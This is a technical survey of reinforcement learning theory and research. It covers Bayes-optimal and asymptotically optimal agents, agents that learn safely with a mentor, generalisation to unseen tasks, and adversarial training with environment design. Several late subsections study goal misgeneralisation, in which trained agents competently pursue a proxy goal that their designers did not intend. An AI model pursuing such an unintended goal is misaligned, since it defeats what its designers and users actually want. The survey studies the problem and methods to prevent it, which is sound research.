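Research on general reinforcement learning examines how well a single agent can perform under such weak assumptions. The task's responses may depend on the agent's entire history, so the agent may never be in the same situation twice.

Hutter considers a finite or countably infinite class of tasks. A designer gives each task $\theta$ a prior weight $w(\theta) > 0$, with the weights adding up to 1, and picks the policy with the highest expected return under this Bayes mixture. A policy is self-optimising if, on every task in the class, its average reward per step approaches that of the best policy for that task. Some classes, such as the locking doors, have no self-optimising policy. Hutter proves that whenever a class has one, the designer's policy is self-optimising too.

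The proof uses the inequality that turned an average regret of $\varepsilon$ into a bound of $\varepsilon/p$ on a task with probability $p$. Let $\Delta_T$ be the mean regret of some self-optimising policy over $T$ steps, weighted by $w$. The Bayes policy $\pi_B$ has the lowest possible mean regret, so its own mean is at most $\Delta_T$, and hence

$$G_T(\pi_B;\theta) \le \frac{\Delta_T}{w(\theta)}.$$

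Since $\Delta_T/T$ tends to zero, so does the regret per step on each task. The smallest weight gives a bound for all tasks if the class is finite, but in an infinite class the weights get arbitrarily small, so the inequality gives no common bound and guarantees only pointwise convergence.

Hutter also proves that the Bayes policy is Pareto-optimal for any class, which means that no other policy does at least as well on every task and better on one. This is a weak property, since "always open left" also has it in the locking-doors example. Any policy that sometimes opens the right door does worse when the prize is on the left.

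Ergodic MDPs have self-optimising policies. Hutter's construction acts at random for about $T^{2/3}$ of its $T$ steps (about 10,000 in a million), estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that is best for those estimates. The random phase takes up about $T^{-1/3}$ of the steps, and the estimation error is also of order $T^{-1/3}$. The average reward per step therefore falls short of the optimum by at most $c_\theta T^{-1/3}$, where the constant $c_\theta$ depends on the task. This constant can be huge, because an agent that acts at random may take exponentially long to reach a state that requires a long, specific sequence of actions.

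With discounted rewards, Hutter needs the effective horizon to grow without limit. The effective horizon is the stretch of future steps that carries most of the remaining weight. It grows if a reward at step $t$ has weight $1/t^2$. Under geometric discounting it has a fixed length, so an exploration phase long enough to give accurate estimates would use up much of it.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, study a much larger class, which consists of every deterministic task that a program can compute, including tasks with traps. Let $V_t(\pi;\theta)$ be the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, given the history so far, divided by the total discount weight that remains. With rewards between 0 and 1, this value also lies between 0 and 1. Let $V_t^*(\theta)$ be the best value that any policy could achieve from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically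 optimal if

$$V_t^*(\theta) - V_t(\pi;\theta) \to 0 \quad\text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of this difference tends to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they take up a vanishing fraction of the time.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, for any computable discounting rule. In one task, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must at some point stop choosing "down" many times in a row. A second task is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long unbroken run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for ever. The policy gets the same rewards in both tasks, so it behaves the same way and never unlocks the higher reward. From that point on, it falls short of the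 optimum in the second task by at least 1/4.

Randomised agents can avoid this problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a randomised agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in every task with computable probabilities. The result requires a bounded effective horizon, which geometric discounting provides. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores less and less often but never stops for good. Inq instead bases its probability of exploring on how much it expects to learn. Its prior contains finite uncertainty, so it has a finite amount to learn and its exploration fades out.

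The weak version is easier to meet, but it also depends on the discounting. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter describe a weakly asymptotically optimal policy that goes through a fixed list of tasks and acts on the first one consistent with everything it has observed. It also explores at random in occasional bursts that get longer over time. This policy is not computable, and no computable deterministic policy can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in the class, because another program could predict its actions and define a task that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something else. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that this matters much in practice, since the world is not usually set up to oppose the agent, but they make an exception for environments that contain another learner.

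If the weight at step $t$ is $1/(t(t+1))$, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not. At step $t$, about half of the remaining weight lies beyond step $2t$, so a large reward may be worth having even if the agent must explore for $t$ steps in a row to unlock it. The agent loses too much if it keeps exploring for that long, but may miss the reward if it stops. However, the same discounting rule satisfies Hutter's condition for ergodic MDPs. There, a growing horizon lets the agent explore enough without losing too much, because the exploration it needs doesn't grow with its age. In the larger class, the necessary exploration can grow as fast as the horizon.

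### Finite classes

Sunehag and Hutter obtain more concrete guarantees for finite classes under geometric discounting. Their agent is optimistic. It considers every task that fits its history, picks the one that offers the highest return, and follows the best policy for that task until an observation contradicts it. The agent then discards the task and picks again. If all tasks are deterministic and the true one is in the class, the agent acts optimally from some step onwards. The number of steps at which its expected future return is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best available is at most

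$$(|\Theta| - 1)\,\frac{-\ln\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For 100 tasks, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 4,600 steps. The same bound holds for every task in the class, but it grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and Sunehag and Hutter say that no better rate is possible in general. For the combination locks, the number of tasks doubles with each extra digit.

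They improve on this for classes with structure. Suppose an observation consists of 20 binary features, each with a fixed but unknown value. That makes about a million possible tasks, but 40 "laws", each giving the value of one feature, are enough to describe them all. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent can rule out every task that relies on that law, so it can be wrong at most 20 times. A combination lock that clicks at each correct digit gives the same advantage, because the digits can be found one at a time.

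In stochastic tasks, an observation rarely rules out a task completely. The agent therefore discards a task once the history's probability under that task falls to a fraction $z$ of its highest probability under any of the $|\Theta|$ tasks in the class. With probability at least $1 - z(|\Theta|-1)$, the agent's value eventually comes within any given $\varepsilon$ of the best available and stays there. For 101 tasks and $z = 0.0001$, this bound is 99%.

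The two locking-door tasks are deterministic and form a finite class, so the theorem for deterministic tasks applies to them. An optimistic agent that enters the wrong room still loses all future reward. The guarantee holds even then, because no policy can do better once the door has locked.

### Optimal after a disaster

Lifetime regret compares an agent with the best policy from the start, whereas asymptotic optimality compares it with the best continuation of its own history. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can therefore be asymptotically optimal even after ruining its prospects. If it gets permanently stuck where reward is low whatever it does, no other behaviour would do better from then on. They regard this as an unavoidable consequence of learning in non-ergodic environments.

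Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who created Inq, later argued in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that the standard leads agents into such disasters. They prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable tasks, then any event it might cause, such as its own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some step on, the agent gets no recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

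The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action. If it stopped trying one, there would be a computable task that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. To be optimal in that task, the agent has to try again. If it keeps getting opportunities to do something that destroys it with probability at least $\delta$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\delta)^n$. With $\delta = 0.001$, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

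The theorem assumes that the true task offers no "heaven", a way of getting close to the maximum reward for ever, because an agent in heaven would have nothing left to look for. Cohen and colleagues add that the same conclusion holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including Inq. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents they prove a slightly weaker result, in which opportunities for the event may continue but not at a steady frequency.

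The theorem does not establish when the disaster happens, and the agent may survive because destruction has become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated because, they argue, a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have lost a great deal of ordinary ability. This is a judgement about real-world agents, not part of the proof, and it does not apply to a chess program, which loses no ability by being unable to destroy itself.

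One response is to give up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent may stop exploring when it calculates that exploring further would lower its expected value. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the prior probability that it will never give 1 is 1/2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that it will never give 1 is 102/103, and another attempt would lower the expected value to below 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying the action, so it never gets the higher reward in tasks where the action would have started giving 1 later.

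Another response is to restrict the class of tasks. The proof depends on the agent taking seriously every computable hypothesis, including that one more jump off a cliff will bring endless reward. An agent that can rule out such hypotheses in advance need not test them. Sunehag and Hutter note that their bounds can be taken at face value if the task is safe, meaning that the best achievable future value is the same after every possible history. Cohen and colleagues object that such assumptions are dangerous if they might be false. An algorithm that assumes normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse when real noise isn't normal, but one that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically.

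Sunehag and Hutter also suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that would lead to disaster in some task in its class, and then be optimistic about the rest. This may also rule out the best action. In the example of the locking doors, it rules out both doors, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

An agent that cannot explore safely can ask a mentor for help. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. If the effective horizon is bounded, and the agent's prior has finite uncertainty and includes the true task and the mentor's true policy, then Mentee's probability of asking for help tends to zero, and in the limit its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be. The mentor doesn't need to be an expert,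 but has to avoid the disasters in question.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps. Once an agent entered a trap, it received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor, Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked for help in about 7% of steps. Inq and the other two agents explored until they fell into traps.

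For MDPs with finitely many states, Cohen and colleagues cite a stronger result by Kosoy, in which total regret stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. A result like this also requires the mentor to avoid traps, because a mentor that picked a locking door at random would leave the agent with an expected regret of $T/2$.

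Mentee's guarantee has no such protection against early losses, because it too starts from the history the agent has produced. It compares Mentee's performance with what the mentor could achieve from Mentee's current position, however bad that position is. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may still generalise wrongly and enter a trap that the mentor would have avoided.

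## Why can a policy that is optimal on every training task fail on new ones?

An agent can have zero regret on every training task and do badly on a new one. Sometimes it has learned the wrong goal, like the mouse that always runs to the same corner. But it can also fail when the goal is clear, the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, and its observations contain everything it needs. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that this happens because a limited sample of tasks leaves the agent uncertain, and sequential problems require it to take that uncertainty into account when choosing actions.

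### The zookeeper

In the main example, a robot must find the otters in a zoo and feed them. Each zoo is a task. The robot can read a hand-drawn map, which shows exactly where the otters are, or look through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in every zoo.

With enough practice, the robot reads every training map correctly. If success is worth 1, reading the map has a return of 1 in each training zoo, and looking has a return of 0.95. An agent that maximises its average return over the training zoos will read the map. So will an agent that minimises its largest regret over them, since that regret is 0 for reading and 0.05 for looking.

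Each new zoo has a new map, which the robot reads correctly with some probability $a$. Misreading it gives a regret of 1, so reading has a mean regret of $1 - a$ in new zoos. Looking has a regret of 0.05 in every zoo, so it is better on average whenever $a$ is below 0.95. If $a = 0.9$, for example, reading has a mean regret of 0.1. Looking is then better in both the average and the worst case, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

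Because the maps are accurate, some policy has zero regret in every zoo, whereas no policy could avoid regret on both tasks with the locking doors. But many ways of reading maps fit all the training zoos and give different results in new ones, so the robot can't tell which is right. More training zoos would raise $a$, and once $a$ passed 0.95 the robot should switch to the map.

### The epistemic POMDP

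Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the agent doesn't see the full state. In their version, the epistemic POMDP, the hidden part is whatever the agent failed to learn in training.

Let $D$ be the evidence from training, and let a hypothesis $M$ be a complete account of how every task works, including tasks the agent has not seen. In the zoo example, each hypothesis is one way of matching maps to enclosures. The agent starts with a prior $P(M)$, and the evidence turns it into a posterior $P(M \mid D)$. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP then goes as follows:

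1. Chance draws a hypothesis $M$ from the posterior.
2. The agent acts in a world where $M$ is true until the episode ends. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent observes only $s$.

Each hypothesis about a new zoo corresponds to a task with the same map but a different location for the otters. The robot sees the whole map but doesn't know which of these tasks it is in.

A policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP is

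$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[V(\pi; M)\big].$$

A policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time if the true world is drawn from the prior. Given the evidence, the true world then has the distribution $P(M \mid D)$, so both expectations average the same returns with the same weights. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the Bayes-optimal policy for new tasks.

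The condition on the prior matters because an inaccurate prior can lead the robot to choose the worse option. Suppose the robot's prior leads it to believe that it reads 99% of new maps correctly, when the true figure is 90%. In its epistemic POMDP, using the map scores 0.99 and using the windows scores 0.95, so the robot uses the map and actually scores 0.90.

### Repeating a wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing with ten possible labels. The agent sees one picture and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent must guess again for the same picture, for up to 20 steps.

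An agent learned to label 10,000 pictures using DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. During training, it received the outcome of every possible guess for every picture, which ruled out poor exploration as an explanation for its later mistakes. On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. Two other agents scored equally well in training but better on new pictures. One made the same first guess as the DQN agent, then guessed at random if that was wrong. The other tried the most likely label first and never repeated a label.

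Suppose each agent's first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. The agent that repeats itself loses 20 points on each picture it gets wrong, an average of 2 points per picture overall. An agent that guesses randomly after its first mistake loses about 0.9 points on average. An agent that eliminates labels it has already tried loses about 0.5 even if it tries the remaining nine in an arbitrary order, and 0.1 if its second guess is always right.

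Training did not push DQN to learn any of this, because a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state can be perfect on the training pictures. DQN treats the problem as a fully observed MDP, for which some policy of this kind is optimal. The picture doesn't change after a wrong guess, so such a policy repeats that guess.

In ordinary image classification the agent guesses once, and choosing the likeliest label is the best policy both in training and on new pictures. When the agent can keep guessing until it is right, the best policy for new pictures needs memory. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses should randomise. If it picks label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, it makes $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses on average when $y$ is correct. Without discounting or a time limit, the expected number of mistakes is smallest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to the square root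 of the label's probability. For example, if two labels have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the agent should guess them 75% and 25% of the time. It then makes 0.6 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 for an agent with memory.

### A best policy that is optimal on no task

Looking through the windows is not optimal in any single zoo. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the Bayes-optimal policy may even avoid every action that is optimal in some task. In their example, adapted here to a single choice, two tasks are equally likely:

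| Action | Reward, task 1 | Reward, task 2 | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Second gamble | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each gamble is optimal in one of the two tasks, but abstaining, which is optimal in neither, has the highest average reward and the smallest worst-case regret. A method that only combines the two tasks' optimal policies cannot find it, because both of those policies gamble. If the choice came up many times, an agent with memory could gamble once and then stick to whichever gamble wins, so Ghosh and colleagues state their result for policies without memory.

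Being optimal under nearly every hypothesis isn't enough either. Suppose an action earns 1 per step under hypotheses with a total probability of 99%, and loses 199 per step under the rest. Always taking it is optimal with 99% probability but loses 1 per step on average, whereas tossing a fair coin between acting and doing nothing loses 0.5, and always doing nothing loses nothing.

An agent should randomise only where it is uncertain, so the general randomness that many training methods add does not reliably fix this failure. Ghosh and colleagues use a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each level, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row. After a miss, the agent starts again from the top. An agent without memory should toss a coin at the first level and then keep going the same way, which reaches the goal in half of its attempts. If the tree has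 20 levels and the agent turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each later level, its success rate per attempt falls to about 7%. An agent that moves completely at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

### Results on unseen game levels

Nobody can compute the epistemic POMDP exactly for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels, so that differences between them reflect what the training levels leave uncertain. A combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If two policies each give a different action probability 0.9, the combined policy gives those two actions equal probability, but where all four policies agree, it matches them. LEEP also penalises each policy during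 training for differing from the combined policy.

LEEP was compared with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. LEEP had clearly higher test returns in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it started from, which didn't happen with LEEP. Training several policies without the penalty helped somewhat, but less than LEEP did. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), a thesis that also covers LEEP, gives Maze scores of 5.1 for one policy, 5.9 for two, 6.5 for four and 6.9 for eight.

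*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) compared both algorithms with a newer one, ExpGen, which explores when the policies in its ensemble choose different actions, a sign of uncertainty about what to do. The table shows average scores after training on 200 levels.

| Game and levels | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, training | 9.45 | 9.84 | 9.71 |
| Maze, test | 5.78 | 6.78 | 8.33 |
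| Heist, training | 7.97 | 6.86 | 9.62 |
| Heist, test | 2.54 | 4.42 | 6.91 |

In Maze, the three training scores are within 0.4 points of each other, but the test scores differ by more than 2.5. In Heist, LEEP scored lower than PPO in training but higher on the test. However, LEEP's training score was below PPO's in six of the seven games listed, and in BigFish ExpGen scored 5.95 in training against PPO's 14.24.

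*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the Procgen test, training on the first 200 levels of each game and testing only on later ones. Some recent work also gives the policy memory. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, the policy depends on all past observations and actions, which may reveal the hidden physical properties of the current task.

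Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, improve an already trained agent by training new networks to imitate it (distillation) and averaging their outputs. In one experiment, a robot arm must reach a goal from a shoulder position somewhere on a circle around the goal. The imitators learned from four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and were tested on other positions on the circle. The test return rose from 0.78 with one imitator to 0.86 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred, while the return on the training positions stayed at 1.17.

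The choice of training tasks had a larger effect. With a single imitator, the test return rose from 0.39 with two training positions to 0.78 with four and 1.11 with eight, although the training return stayed within 0.01 of 1.17.

Weltevrede and colleagues also prove a bound for problems with this kind of symmetry. If the original agent is optimal on the training tasks, however bad it is elsewhere, then the return of $N$ averaged imitators on test tasks falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

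$$\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how far a test task can be from the nearest training task. For the arm, it is about 1.41 with two training positions, 0.77 with four and 0.39 with eight. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the network, the data and other factors. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and smooth dynamics and rewards, and Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the bound could be too large to be useful. They therefore ran a further test in Four Rooms, a grid world that breaks most of these assumptions. The original agent scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 on new layouts. An average of ten agents trained to imitate it matched its training score and did significantly better on new layouts when the imitators learned from a wide range of situations. Collecting the extra data took about 12% as many steps as training the original agent.

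### How many training tasks are enough?

The answer depends on the standard used to judge the policy. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish two standards in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*. A policy is near-optimal in expectation if its average return is close to that of the best single policy for the task distribution. It is near-optimal in instance if its average return is close to what policies tailored to each task would achieve, which means its mean regret is small.

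No amount of training can guarantee that an agent meets the second standard without practice on the test task. Ye and colleagues prove this with tasks whose best actions conflict, like the doors without the sign. If a prize is equally likely to be behind any of ten doors, the best single policy wins a tenth of the time, so mean regret is 0.9 even for a learner that knows the distribution perfectly. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that the same impossibility holds when an agent learns only from recorded data, because that setting is even harder.

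The first standard needs a finite number of tasks. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode, and suppose that total reward is at most 1. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best single policy, with probability at least 2/3, after training on about

$$\frac{HSA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

sampled tasks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Running it several times and keeping the best result raises the probability. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 400,000 tasks. If the policy instead has $d$ adjustable parameters and changes smoothly with them, $d$ replaces $HSA$. Either way, halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of tasks, as in ordinary supervised learning.

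A learner can face obstacles other than the number of tasks. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) count only the learner's queries, not the tasks it samples. Each query reveals the result of one action in one state. The tasks look easy. They all share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, and the rewards for any given action differ between tasks by at most order $1/H$. The learner can solve each task on its own quickly, and one policy is optimal on all of them from the starting state.

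Even so, they prove that in the worst case any learner needs a number of queries of order

$$\min\{A^H, 2^d\}$$

to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best, where the comparison is with linear policies and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 30 steps and at least 30 features, that is about a billion. The proof hides the one path that works for every task among all the paths through a tree. It doesn't contradict the bound from Ye and colleagues, which grows with the number of states, because a tree of that depth has about a billion states too.

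A two-step example shows why solving the tasks separately doesn't help. Suppose the first move is A or B. After A, going left wins in task 1 and going right wins in task 2. After B, going left wins in both. Solving each task separately makes A look as good as B, because either move can lead to a win in each task. But no single policy that starts with A wins in both tasks unless it can tell them apart.

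Malik and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring one policy to be near-optimal on every task from every state, not just from the start. A simple algorithm then works. At each step it samples some tasks, estimates the best return available in each after every possible action, and picks the action with the highest average. If the policy is exactly optimal and the estimates are exact, the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, when the number of tasks sampled for each step is

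$$n = \frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2HA}{\delta}.$$

For 10 steps, 4 actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 74,000 tasks per step. The guarantee still requires the tasks to share deterministic transitions, which Malik and colleagues call very restrictive in practice. They expect the exact condition for efficient generalisation to lie between their two conditions.

### Practice on the new task

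If an agent may practise on the new task for $K$ episodes, it can approach the return of a policy tailored to that task. Training on other tasks beforehand helps it learn the new task faster. In Ye and colleagues' method, the agent collects a small set of policies that includes a good one for nearly every task, and records the return it should expect from each. On a new task, it tries the policy with the highest expected return and discards it if the actual return doesn't match. This method resembles Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent.

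Ignoring logarithmic factors, typical bounds on total regret without earlier training are of order $\sqrt{SAHK}$. The method from Ye and colleagues replaces $SAH$ in this bound with the number of tasks needed to cover nearly all of the probability. If that number is 100 and $SAH$ is 4,000, the bound falls by a factor of about six. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

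Prior knowledge helps less as the agent practises on a new task, because it stays fixed while the agent keeps learning from the task. Ye and colleagues prove that, for some families of tasks, even exact knowledge of the task distribution reduces regret by at most a factor of 16 once $K$ is large enough. They conclude that when large regret is unacceptable and the agent can't practise on the new task, designers should train it in an environment close to the real one rather than rely on a diverse set of tasks.

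Keeping regret low during training can leave an agent badly prepared for new tasks. Xu, Zhang and Murphy (2024), in *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting*, consider a learner that spends $T$ steps on one task and must then choose a fixed policy for a second task with a different reward. For example, a health app might at first reward only healthy behaviour, and its designers might later decide to count users' response rates too. The learner keeps its regret low on the first task by avoiding actions that do badly there, so it gathers little data about them, and one of them may be the best action in the second task. If its regret on the first task grows at the lowest possible rate, its shortfall on the second can be of order $T^{-1/4}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for pure exploration. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01 after 10,000 steps.

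## Does training on the tasks an agent does worst at make it succeed on all of them?

A random sample of tasks may include very few of the rare ones that an agent fails, so training longer on that sample does little to correct those failures. The alternative is to search for the tasks with the highest regret and train on them. In theory, this leads to a minimax regret policy. For that policy to succeed on every task, some policy must be able to do so, the search must be able to find the rare tasks, and the regret estimates and the reward must be correct on those tasks.

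### An adversary that designs tasks

Dennis and colleagues call this approach unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies an environment with some parameters left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses their values. Each set of values defines a task. Nobody has to specify in advance how often each task should come up.

An adversary that looks for high regret needs to know the best possible return on each task, which is usually unknown. The method that Dennis and colleagues propose, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. One round of training goes as follows:

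1. The adversary builds a maze. It places the agent, then the goal, then the walls one at a time.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm subtracts the agent's average return from the antagonist's best return, which gives the estimated regret.
4. The agent learns to lower this number, while the adversary and the antagonist learn to raise it.

The adversary gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, because the agent and the antagonist both fail in it. If faster solutions earn more, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the agent still fails. Suppose the agent earns 0 in two mazes, and the antagonist earns 0.9 in the short one and 0.6 in the long one. The adversary then prefers the short maze until the agent learns to solve it, so the mazes get harder as the agent improves.

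Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent has a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium where the agent cannot gain by changing its policy, and the adversary and antagonist cannot gain even by changing theirs together. The adversary and antagonist then act as a single opponent in a zero-sum game over regret, so the minimax theorem applies. Without the condition on joint changes, the agent is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

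In tests on mazes designed by people, PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials. Agents trained with domain randomisation, which draws every training task from a fixed distribution, solved neither.

Many later methods don't use a learned maze builder. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates tasks at random, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer for training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the tasks in the buffer, and keeps an edited version if its estimated regret is high.

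### Learning the wrong goal

The mouse that runs to the top-left corner instead of looking for cheese is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but uses its abilities to pursue a goal that the designer didn't intend. Training doesn't remove this mistaken goal, called a proxy, because pursuing it leads to the same behaviour as pursuing the true goal in nearly every training task.

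Abdel Sadek and colleagues divide tasks by whether they can reveal the mistake. In a non-distinguishing task, such as a maze with cheese in the corner, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a $C$-distinguishing task, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. Distinguishing tasks occur with probability $\alpha$ in training and a higher probability $\beta$ after deployment, and all other tasks are non-distinguishing.

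Their first theorem concerns training for the highest average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, that policy may pursue the proxy perfectly after deployment and fall short of the best true return by more than $\beta C$. This can happen because such a policy, like the mouse that always runs to the corner, loses at most $\alpha$ on the training average. With $\alpha = 0.001$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, the shortfall after deployment exceeds 0.72.

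The theorem proves only that such a policy is good enough to pass. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't model.

The second theorem shows that if the policy observes the task and is within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret, its true return after deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, however large $\beta$ is. The policy can still pursue the proxy where this lowers its true return by no more than $\varepsilon$.

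Both theorems use the same $\varepsilon$, but a worst-case error of 0.01 is much harder to achieve than an average error of 0.01. The second theorem therefore shows only that training against an adversary rules out a harmful proxy if the training succeeds, not that a given amount of training will succeed.

Robustness to every possible shift also requires a policy to have near-minimax regret, so all training methods meant to produce that robustness have the same set of target policies, whether or not they use an adversary.

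The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If a programming error also rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, running there would produce no measured regret. Regret would therefore not lead the adversary to select those mazes, and training on them would reinforce the mistake.

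### Finding the rare tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds where the agent, a mouse, sees the entire maze. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy is going to the dish. In the third, Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys and uses up a key to open each chest, which earns the reward. Ordinary mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use.

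The experiments varied $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing mazes in training, from 0.00001 to 0.1 and tested the agents on a set of only distinguishing mazes. With domain randomisation, agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of training mazes were distinguishing in the corner and key worlds, or about 1% in the dish world. They still did well in ordinary mazes, so they had learned to navigate, but to the wrong destination. Much longer training in the dish world helped only slightly.

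PLR and ACCEL usually selected distinguishing mazes more often than the generator produced them. In the corner world, every version of these methods learned the true goal at $\alpha = 0.01$, where domain randomisation failed. The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact regret, computed by solving each maze with a graph algorithm. It was robust in all three worlds at every positive $\alpha$ tested, even when only one generated maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

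Other combinations failed once distinguishing mazes became rare enough. PLR can only replay mazes the generator has already produced, and ACCEL's edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, such as moving the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even at $\alpha = 0$. The adversary can therefore do without examples of the rare tasks as long as it has some way to construct them.

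The search is larger still when a task includes an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that keeps a separate buffer of high-regret environments for each opponent in a population. It can therefore find difficult pairings of environment and opponent that it might miss if it chose the two separately.

### Estimating regret

Keys and Chests was the exception to the good results, as ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than domain randomisation. Without the graph algorithm, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret as the highest return recorded in a maze minus the agent's current average there. High returns are hard to get by chance in a maze with only three chests, so the best recorded return can be far below the best possible one. The estimated regret is then too low in the mazes the agent needs to train on. ACCEL's greater freedom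 to change the buffer worsened the problem, because it also based its edits on the wrong estimates.

For example, suppose success is worth 1 and the agent solves a maze 1% of the time. If a perfect policy exists, the agent's true regret on that maze is 0.99. But there is an 82% chance that it fails all of its first 20 attempts, and then its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze.

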